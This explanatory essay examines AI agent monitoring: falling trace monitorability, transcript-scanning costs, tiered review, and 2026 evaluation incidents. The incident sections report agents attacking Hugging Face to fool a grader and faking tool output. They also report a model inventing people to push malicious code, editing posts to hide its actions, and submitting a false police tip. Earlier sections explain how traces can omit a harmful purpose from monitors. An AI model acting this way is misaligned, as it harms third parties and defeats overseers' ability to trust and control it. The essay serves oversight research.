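OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model could still use its trace for the innocent parts of a harmful task. Someone planning a revolution can use a notebook that the police will read to keep track of train times, as long as the notebook doesn't mention the revolution. Similarly, a trace might contain plenty of real reasoning and leave out only its purpose.

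The essay also gives reasons to doubt that greater ability explains the whole decline. The drop was larger than earlier trends suggested, reinforcement learning had begun to increase control instead of reducing it, and OpenAI had changed the architecture. Its November study supports part of each side's case, because better text prediction and some architectural changes both helped models reason without writing. Comparing two models that differed only in their loops would show how much the loops contributed, but only OpenAI could do that. If the company is right that the loops hardly matter, the outlook for traces is worse, because removing the loops wouldn't restore the lost evidence.

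A decline in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor flags 80 of an older model's 100 bad runs and 40 of a newer model's, the newer model could have had 50 bad runs at the same 80% catch rate, or 100 at a 40% catch rate. That large a fall seems unlikely for a monitor that also checks the model's actions, but a smaller one could account for some of the drop in flags.

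OpenAI addressed a similar problem when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. One section reported how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. The revision emphasised that the measure covered only reasoning the model put into words. A lower score might mean that the model thinks about grading and monitoring less often, or only that it writes about them less often.

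### Training traces to be more informative

Some of the loss may be reversible. In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and two colleagues proposed an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about what the model goes on to do. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) explains that the method needs neither a monitor nor examples labelled as good or bad. The model therefore isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor, which was the problem in the coding experiments.

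The method relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the instructions, C the trace and Y the output, the standard definition is

**I(C; Y | X) = average of [log p(Y | X, C) − log p(Y | X)]**

Suppose an agent can take one of four actions, and a reader who knows only its instructions would give each a 25% chance. If the trace raises the reader's estimate for the action the agent then takes to 95%, it has supplied log₂(0.95 / 0.25), or about 1.9 bits of information. A trace that doesn't help the reader predict the action leaves the estimate at 25% and supplies none. Rewarding traces that help predict the action discourages a model from writing one thing and doing another.

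The researchers tried this training on three models with damaged traces. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to get past a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents that made its traces less monitorable. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses and made the traces more relevant to the final answers.

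An informative trace can still omit what an overseer most wants to know. In the sales example, "I'll skip customers without a country" would predict the agent's edit almost perfectly, but it leaves out the remark that nobody will check. The researchers had shown a related limit in February, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). For a monitor to work, it is necessary but not sufficient that the trace contains information about the output, because the monitor may fail to extract that information or may misjudge what it has extracted.

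The three damaged models are also easier cases than Astra in one respect, because researchers knew what had harmed their traces and could train against it. If a model writes less because it needs to write less, rewarding informative traces might still make it write more, but the text might become a report on decisions already made instead of the working memory those decisions depend on. Such a report would be useful while the model was honest, but it would be a weaker safeguard against a dishonest model, which could leave something out without interfering with the task.

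### Reading now or preparing for less readable traces

The decline has led people at OpenAI to opposite conclusions about how much to rely on traces. Joshua Achiam argued that traces were always too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety, and that developers shouldn't organise their efforts around keeping them legible. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, particularly if they have no replacement. *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes both, warns against giving up on traces but says that relying on them indefinitely would be a bigger mistake.

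Shavit's argument gives organisations a reason to read more traces now, because the value of traces may be temporary and some of what they reveal will remain useful afterwards. Each new kind of misconduct found in a trace, like the trick that Baker and colleagues found with their monitor, can be used to test monitors that are given only a model's actions. An organisation that waits until traces are uninformative will have fewer known examples for building those monitors.

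Achiam's argument is a reason to spend on evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. The most durable kind is a record made by the systems the agent uses, such as a bank's log of payments or a server's log of connections. Investigators can compare these logs with the agent's account. The logs can't show why the agent acted, but they still record what it did, even if the model reasons silently.

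Another possibility is to examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of these activations as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of an AI reviewer, automated investigations and people. In May, however, UK AISI judged that such methods weren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted in September that monitors based on a model's internal workings would outperform trace monitors within a year. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted this and noted that such monitors could also do better simply because traces had become worthless.

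The two approaches overlap in what needs to be stored. A developer who keeps the exact text of a run and the version of the model that produced it can later feed the text back through the model and recompute nearly the same activations. A better probe in 2028 could therefore examine a run from 2026, if somebody kept both the text and the model. A summarised trace wouldn't be enough, and a customer without access to the model couldn't recompute the activations.

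How much of a budget to spend on traces depends on the work. Traces are likely to stay informative longest for long tasks, such as a research project lasting several days. For quick decisions, such as whether to approve a refund or which of two files to delete, a model like Astra may already need no written reasoning, so money is better spent on action records and limits on access.

Reading traces doesn't always add less when they become less informative, because monitoring actions alone may be getting less effective too. UK AISI's sandbox test suggests that some models' actions are becoming less revealing, although action-only monitors reportedly worked better on Astra than on earlier models. If an action-only monitor's catch rate falls from 52% to 30% while that of a monitor that also reads traces falls from 80% to 65%, the gain from reading traces rises from 28 points to 35. An organisation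 that tracked only the quality of its traces might therefore stop reading them when doing so would add the most.

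## What full inspection costs and how the cost can be cut

How much reading is worthwhile also depends on the time and money it takes. Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis hasn't become standard practice because doing it well takes both, and evaluators rarely have to answer for skipping it. The time and money go into storing transcripts, running the models that read them, waiting for checks that hold up the agent, having people look at alarms, and building scanners that work.

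### Storage, reading and delay

Text is cheap to store. A billion tokens take up about 4 gigabytes, which would cost about a dollar to keep for a year at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's published figures to estimate that agents on the company's most-used internal platform produce 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. If these averaged 100,000 tokens, keeping a year's worth would cost roughly $21,000 to $42,000 a month, which is little for a company of that size. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning that a bank couldn't afford to log everything is therefore more convincing about processing the records than about storing them. They also point out that several companies may each hold part of the record and not share it, which cheaper storage wouldn't solve.

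The cost of reading depends heavily on when the monitor reads. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 5,000 tokens to the transcript. A monitor that reads the finished transcript processes 500,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole history before each action processes 5,000 tokens the first time, 10,000 the second, and so on:

**5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 25.25 million tokens**

That is about 50 times as much. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which narrows the gap. The monitor could also read only the last few steps, but then it may miss the instruction that an action violates.

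Checking before each action also slows the agent down. If every check takes two seconds, 100 actions take about three minutes longer. If the monitor also holds five of those actions for a person who takes ten minutes to answer each one, the run takes another 50 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions are already idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

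Running a slow check alongside the agent can reduce the delay. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, describes how OpenAI sometimes does this with a model that reasons about whether content is safe. Smaller, faster classifiers select the content for that model to assess. However, a parallel check may finish too late to stop the agent from acting.

### The bill for one evaluation

The hacking exercises that Dubois and colleagues use as their example make it possible to estimate the cost of scanning a whole evaluation. With 400 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens, there are at most a billion tokens to read. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner model. At their launch in 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and Sonnet 4 cost $3, so one full reading would cost:

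- GPT-5: 1,000 million tokens × $1.25 per million = $1,250
- Claude Sonnet 4: 1,000 million tokens × $3 per million = $3,000

A newer scanner may cost more or less, and the bill would change in proportion. The scanner's output adds only a few dollars if it writes a short explanation for each run. A billion tokens is an upper bound, since many agents finish before they reach the limit. If the limit counts text again every time the agent's model rereads it, each stored transcript will be far shorter than 2.5 million tokens.

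Reading the reasoning is only part of the cost. The table below uses the Sonnet 4 price and an assumed rate of $100 an hour for a researcher's time.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 4 gigabytes for a year | $1 |
| Writing the rubric and prompt | 16 hours | $1,600 |
| Trial scans | 40 runs, read five times | $1,500 |
| Full scan | 400 runs, read once | $3,000 |
| Labelling runs to check the scanner | 100 runs at 10 minutes each | $1,667 |
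| Reviewing flagged runs | 20 runs at $20 each | $400 |
| Total | | About $8,200 |

This comes to about $20 per run, and people's time accounts for 45% of it. At GPT-5's price, the total falls to about $5,500, and people's time makes up two thirds. A cheaper scanner model therefore cuts the total by a smaller percentage than the drop in the model's price, because the cost of people's time stays the same. Having people read everything is unrealistic. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read 130 billion tokens, so a billion would take about 30 years.

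Open-ended investigations cost much more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. If nearly all of that went on the transcripts, each cost about $300, 15 times the estimate above. The transcripts were extremely long, and the investigators had many questions to answer rather than one defined behaviour to find. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

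OpenAI's own search was larger still. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the company had scanned more than 7 billion logs by early August, using 3 million hours of processor time. Three infrastructure experts valued this time at $4 million to $15 million. A cost of $7 million would be about a tenth of a cent per log. Forlini notes that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its research budget instead of buying more, in which case the search also delayed research.

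### Building and checking a scanner

Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps: defining the purpose, organising the logs, exploring them, narrowing the question, building a scanner, validating it and using the results. The full scan comes near the end. Their refusal scanner shows how the early steps prevent expensive mistakes later.

The researchers wanted to find out whether a surprisingly low score on the hacking exercises was valid. They collected 1,247 transcripts from four models and left out incomplete runs. This reduced the amount of reading, but an evaluator who does the same may discard the runs in which a tool broke or the agent crashed.

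They then read some low-scoring runs and saw agents decline important steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. The word search described earlier found too few of these cases, but reading the runs narrowed their question from why agents failed to whether refusals caused the failures. They could then list signs of refusal for a scanner to find.

The researchers first tried the language-model scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more, keeping the earlier results to avoid paying for them twice. In these trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they changed the prompt to make its job clearer. If they had started with the full set, they might have had to pay for the whole scan again.

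For the comparison with a researcher's labels, Kirgis and colleagues labelled 25% of their data, but say they found it hard to decide how many labels were enough. They also found agents that gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same labelled set. Reusing the labels saves money, but a rubric revised to correct particular errors tends to do well on the runs that contained them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend a separate set for the final check.

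With the finished scanner, an evaluator can compare refusals across models or rerun the affected tasks. If the model behind the scanner changes, the evaluator needs to validate the scanner again but can reuse the labels.

Ready-made scanners can save evaluators some of the work of building their own. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists scanners for refusals, for models recognising that they are being tested, and for attempts to use unavailable tools. Evaluators still need to check that these scanners work on their own transcripts.

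The more cases without faults a scanner flags, the less human checking it saves. In the airline study, the researchers would have saved 15 manual checks by checking only the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged, but they would have missed two faulty tasks.

### Four ways to read less

Sampling gives the largest and most predictable saving, because reading a tenth of the runs costs about a tenth as much. It works well for common faults. If 80 of 400 runs contain refusals, a random sample of 40 will almost certainly include some. If only four runs contain cheating, the sample has about a 65% chance of missing them all. Choosing runs that look suspicious makes it more likely to catch them, but the sample then no longer gives a fair estimate of how common the problem is.

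Filtering by message type means giving the scanner only certain kinds of message, such as tool calls or reasoning. A scanner looking for unavailable tools needs only the tool outputs, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that one judging whether an agent cheated also needs the agent's instructions. In the sales example, a filter that kept only tool calls and outputs would remove the rule about the customer database and the remark that nobody would check the totals.

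Filtering can also improve accuracy. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that monitors often did better with only part of the sequence of reasoning and tool calls. In one test with sabotaged code, a method that extracted relevant material before evaluating it raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best approach. Deciding what is relevant also takes some reading, so filtering may save less than the amount of text removed suggests.

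Splitting a long transcript doesn't save money by itself, because the scanner still reads every part. It can cost slightly more, because the instructions are repeated. If the scanner needs 3,000 tokens of instructions with each of ten parts, it reads 530,000 tokens for a 500,000-token transcript. But models often overlook things in the middle of long texts, so splitting may allow a cheaper model to do the job. A scanner that reads each part separately can miss a pattern that runs across them, such as a plan that changes halfway through or an action that breaks a rule from the beginning.

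Once a transcript is split into parts, the scanner can stop at the first hit. This saves a lot of reading only when hits are common and come early. If 1% of runs contain the behaviour and it appears halfway through on average, stopping there avoids 0.5% of the reading. The scanner also misses anything that happens after the hit. Dubois and colleagues considered both splitting and early stopping for their refusal scanner but rejected them, because some models refuse at first and later do the task. A scanner that stopped at the refusal couldn't have distinguished these models from those that never tried.

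### Tiered review

In tiered review, a cheap check covers every run, and an expensive check reads only the runs that the cheap one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces the method to a 2001 system for finding objects in images. That system's first layer used little computation to reject most of the image regions that didn't contain the object, leaving the heavier computation for ambiguous cases.

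A bad run has to get through both checks to count as caught. If the second check does equally well on everything it receives, then:

**overall catch rate = first check's catch rate × second check's catch rate**

Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are bad. The first check costs 1 cent per run. The second is the monitor from the worked example, which reads actions and traces, costs 30 cents per run, and catches 80% of the bad runs it checks. The table leaves out the cost of human review.

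| First check | Bad runs passed on | Innocent runs passed on | Bad runs caught in the end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 999 | 48 | About $1,300 |
| Loose | 90 | 9,990 | 72 | About $4,000 |
| Very loose | 98 | 39,960 | 78 | About $13,000 |
| None: the monitor reads everything | 100 | 99,900 | 80 | $30,000 |

With the strict first check, even a perfect second check would catch only 60 of the 100 bad runs. The loose check keeps 90% of the benefit of reading everything for about 13% of the cost. Reading everything instead of using the loose check catches eight more bad runs for about $26,000 more, or roughly $3,250 each. Under the decision rule above, the extra spending is worthwhile if each additional catch prevents a loss larger than that.

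A company can't easily measure what its first check misses by reading a few of the runs that the check cleared. After the loose check, ten bad runs remain among about 90,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would include a bad run only about one time in nine. To measure how often the check catches rare failures, the company needs to test it on bad runs that it has made or collected itself.

### Anthropic's fall from 23% to 1%

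Srikumar and Nguyen's main evidence that tiering is affordable is that Anthropic cut the computing used by its misuse filters from 23% of the model's computing to about 1%. The 23% figure comes from the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's original paper on these filters. One filter screened what users wrote, and another screened the model's answers. Anthropic calculated the overhead by counting the tokens each filter would read and write, using average lengths from 1,000 random exchanges on Claude.ai. *Exstill* gives the result as 23.7%. The filters wrote almost nothing, so nearly all of the overhead came from reading.

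*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's later paper, describes the two-stage design that uses less computing. Linear probes check the activations that the main model has already computed, and a separate classifier runs the check that needs more computing. On exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a combination of probes and a small classifier used a hundredth of the computing that the small classifier used alone, and the combination could also be harder to get past.

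This is consistent with the limit on two-stage systems, because Anthropic set all the versions to refuse the same share of a collection of ordinary conversations, 0.1%. If two checks each wrongly flag 3% of innocent exchanges and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.09% of those exchanges. Each check can therefore flag exchanges much more readily than a single check with the same refusal rate, so each misses less. Anthropic also found that the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent of each other than those of two classifiers.

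The 1% is Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, according to *Exstill*, not a before-and-after measurement of a single system. The percentage also depends on the main model's cost, since a filter that adds 10% to the cost of a cheap model adds only 1% to the cost of a model ten times as expensive. But the newer design still seems to be an improvement. *Exstill* reports that the original filters increased refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the newer system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

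The figure is a poor guide to the cost of inspecting agents, because these filters look for dangerous content in an exchange, while an agent's misconduct may become clear only after hundreds of ordinary-looking steps. A company that rents its model also can't run probes, because it can't see the model's activations. For its first check, it would have to use word searches, simple measurements of each step or a small language model.

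### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has taken a more expensive approach with its own staff's coding agents. In March 2026, it said it was monitoring 99.9% of their traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. The remaining traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The monitor read the instructions, reasoning and tool calls, usually within about 30 minutes of a session ending, and passed more serious cases to people. OpenAI had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no deliberate sabotage.

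Having a strong model read everything avoids missing problems that a cheap first check would overlook. However, a model may share the blind spots of the agents it monitors, especially if they run on the same model, so OpenAI also used other monitors, including older ones. Reading everything is expensive at a larger scale. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI later added misalignment monitoring to all of Astra's tool use for outside customers and acknowledged that the computing cost was significant.

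Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 internal coding sessions went to human review. So few reviews could mean that the agents almost always behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong.

At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filters and AI-written summaries then reduce these to about 50 for people to review. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. But the filters and summaries discard 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts, so they are even more selective than the monitors. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review.

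GovAI argues that outsiders can't tell from such figures how well the monitoring works. Anthropic measures its catch rate before the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case its employees had noticed on their own, but GovAI says this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information on its offline monitoring.

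Besides coverage, GovAI wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach human review and how many of those the reviewers escalate. Together, the three figures would give an estimate of the whole system's catch rate. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its traffic, 48% of the attacks in it reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. The system would then catch about 43% of attacks, even though the company could truthfully report almost complete coverage. GovAI also asks for synthetic attacks that resemble what a misaligned agent might do. If the attacks were too crude, the 43% estimate would be too high.

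Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberate flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, into agents' ordinary work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. American airport security already tests its staff this way, by adding images of weapons to their live X-ray screens. The results may be too favourable if reviewers suspect a test. Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. At 50 reviews a week, five planted cases would use a tenth of Anthropic's capacity.

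Outsiders could run some of these tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside the companies check whether people properly escalate and review the flags. In a first trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This was little work relative to the scale of the system, which processes millions of transcripts.

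### Whether to pay for more runs instead

An evaluator with a fixed budget who pays for transcripts to be read has less money for other work. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that the money would be better spent on more runs or more tasks, especially when a leading model has to read million-token transcripts several times while researchers refine a rubric.

They answer that reading a transcript costs less than producing one. An agent's model processes the growing transcript again at every step, whereas a judge reads it only a few times. In the 100-step example, the agent's model processes 25.25 million tokens, so reading the finished transcript once adds only 2% to the input. The difference is smaller if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed. The agent's input then costs as much as about 3 million new tokens, so one reading adds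 17% to that cost and three add about half.

The exact percentage matters less than what the money buys. If an agent passes about half of 400 independent runs, its score has a margin of error of about 4.9 percentage points. Spending another 17% on runs would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points, but it wouldn't correct a fault that affects every batch of runs in the same way. UK AISI's model B4 refused in at least 30% of its attempts. More attempts would have made its score more precise, but the score would still have mixed inability with refusal. Repeating the 25 faulty airline tasks wouldn't have helped either.

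The objection is stronger once an evaluator has found and repaired such faults. If the model, tasks and tools haven't changed since the last careful review, more runs may well be a better use of the money. The airline study's results on persuasion, for instance, needed more than 13 tasks. More runs also give rare misconduct more chances to occur, but someone or something still has to read the runs to notice it.

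Kirgis and colleagues go further and say that reading a small set of logs closely provides more information than doing more runs. They give no experiment comparing the two at equal cost, and the claim can't hold for every evaluation. The claim is most plausible for the first few dozen transcripts from a new test, when nobody knows whether the tools work or the grader is fair. An evaluator who can afford 400 runs could start with 40, read them, fix any faults and then pay for the other 360. An evaluator who found a broken tool only after all 400 runs could have to pay for most of them again.

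## What the 2026 evaluation incidents show about recording and timing

Because traces cost so little to keep, an organisation could store all of them and read them only when something seems wrong. OpenAI, UK AISI and Anthropic in effect did this in 2026, when agents they were testing took unauthorised action against real people and companies. The stored transcripts showed much of what the agents had done and why, but nobody read them until after the agents had acted.

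| Incident | When the agents acted | What led to the discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | A security alert on 19 July about activity in OpenAI's own systems | About eight days from the start of the break-in |
| Agents in UK AISI's hacking tests target real people | 25–28 July | A security alert on 28 July about data leaving a test system | Up to three days |
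| Claude gains access to an outside organisation's systems during a hacking test | January | A further search of stored transcripts in August | About seven months |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. METR found that about 1,200 agents still exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

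OpenAI's staff had noticed early signs of the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were also using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after a server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and made some repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The leaders of incident response had not yet understood how much the message board mattered.

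These alerts were about symptoms, such as odd network activity or a failed server. The agents' traces contained the explanation. OpenAI already ran monitors that read traces, but mostly on internal coding agents, so the 99.9% coverage it reported for those agents in March did not indicate what it would notice in an evaluation.

### What the traces revealed about motive

After six days at OpenAI with the agents' raw traces, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee concluded that most of the agents seem to have hoped Hugging Face's data would show them how to fool an automated grader. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a security benchmark. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI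 was using a grader that would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating.

METR had AI analysts classify why 100 agents joined the attack at its busiest time. The analysts labeled 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was labeled the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap because an agent could seek records of earlier attempts for either reason. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

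The disagreement matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better wouldn't stop agents that already have them, but repairing impossible tasks might. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

An overseer could have learned some of this without the traces, because the agents also discussed the grader in their messages, which are part of the action record. The traces also showed reasoning that the agents hadn't shared with anyone. One agent reasoned that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of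 which did.

This evidence makes it hard to explain the attack as a misunderstanding. Clearer instructions may help an agent that doesn't know its limits, but many of these agents wrote down the limit and then crossed it.

### When the record itself is wrong

The traces also helped to expose false entries in the action record. In at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7% of those METR examined, agents had deliberately faked the output of a tool. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead, and the agent noted in its trace that the trick had worked. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, apparently to prepare a way of fooling the imagined grader. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on traces.

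METR's automated search missed some fakes that the investigators knew about, so it may have missed subtler ones too. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

Independent logs can expose such fakes, but only if the agent can't reach the system that keeps them. A log made where traffic leaves the test network is much stronger evidence than one on the agent's own machine or on a server it might take over.

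Most of the stored transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the machines had sometimes reset, and none recorded the time of each action. METR had to reconstruct the times, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The investigators could not rerun or question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so the stored text was the only direct evidence of what that model had been thinking.

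How much OpenAI had kept also affected METR's conclusions. METR first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later received 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board, and substantially revised its account. If OpenAI had stored only the runs that looked suspicious at the time, METR might never have received the second set. This is a strong reason to record everything in a high-stakes evaluation, even if nobody expects to read most of it.

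The AI analysts that did most of METR's reading tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript they read. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. METR also couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

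### Whether earlier reading would have stopped it

OpenAI now runs monitors that read traces during training and evaluations, and says that had they been running in July, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the traces were explicit and hundreds of agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI was judging its own system after studying the incident closely. A monitor designed with these runs in mind ought to catch them, and its false-alarm rate on ordinary evaluations matters just as much. METR's investigation can't settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

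Someone would also have had to act on an alert. On 27 June, responders had the essential facts and let the run continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, this requirement to pause by default might have made more difference than a better monitor.

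A monitor might not have needed the traces. In preliminary tests, OpenAI replayed some of the runs through a tool it offers customers for reviewing risky tool calls before they take effect. The tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The incident is therefore better evidence for reviewing actions promptly than for reading traces promptly, although the traces were more useful to the people who later tried to explain it.

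### UK AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI gave the agents in its tests internet access. It was comparing two simulated networks, on which seven models made 122 attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the 19 unsanctioned actions came from ten attempts, about 8% of the total. Claude Mythos 5 made nine of those ten, out of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol made the other, out of its 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases somebody's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

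AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The evaluators began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour, but the first unsanctioned actions dated from 25 July. General security monitoring had detected the problem, and nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time. AISI accepts that monitoring built for that purpose could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

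The delay gave the behaviour time to spread. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. If someone had stopped the first run and removed what it left behind, the later agents would have had nothing to find. After somebody challenged it, an agent also edited its earlier public posts to look harmless. Anyone who checked only the website afterwards would have seen the edited posts, whereas a transcript also contains the edit.

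The traces were harder to interpret than the actions. In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Researchers then re-created the evaluation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, although in the re-creation they were. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

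A monitor that reads "these people are part of the simulation" in a trace may treat the attack as an honest mistake and clear the run. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation in its trace. A monitor could reduce the problem by first checking whether an action reaches someone outside the permitted scope, which it can usually establish from the action alone.

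The finding also shows why reading a stored trace can be only the start of an investigation. A single trace contains the model's stated belief. The researchers had to run the scenario again and compare what the model wrote, what it did and how it answered a direct question to learn how little that belief explained.

AISI has added real-time monitoring, now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access, and has been auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed. The incident also added to a wider concern about whether other models would do the same. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in a new simulated test more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

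### Anthropic's late discoveries

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a false tip to the police that the company took two months to detect and report. If an investigator had acted on the tip in the meantime, reading the transcript later could have shown that the tip was false but couldn't have undone the consequences. A false tip may also be harder to notice than a break-in, because submitting a form looks like ordinary web traffic to a security tool. To establish whether the statement in the form is true, a reviewer needs a transcript showing what the agent had seen and why it was writing.

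Four earlier incidents show how long a problem can go unnoticed in stored transcripts. In each, Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a hacking test. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

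Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company that deleted its transcripts after ninety days would have lost the January run long before anyone looked for it. The first scan relied on evidence that a record of actions alone would contain, so keeping the reasoning made little difference to finding the incidents, though it could help explain them.

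This search comes closest to measuring how often such incidents happen, but four in 481 million isn't a usable rate. Many of those agents probably couldn't reach the internet, and the incidents all came from tests by the same outside partner. Anthropic also ran the search itself, using its own model, and could have missed incidents at either stage. The OpenAI and AISI cases are an even less representative sample, because people investigated them only after a security tool flagged unusual activity.

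According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log them systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for motive, ideally by independent researchers. Systematic logging would also let researchers compare incidents caught early by reading the model's reasoning with those caught late or not at all. Nearly all the public evidence so far concerns failures. If a monitor stopped a similar attack at its first step, the company might not have thought it worth publishing.

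### Why a test can carry the stakes of a deployment

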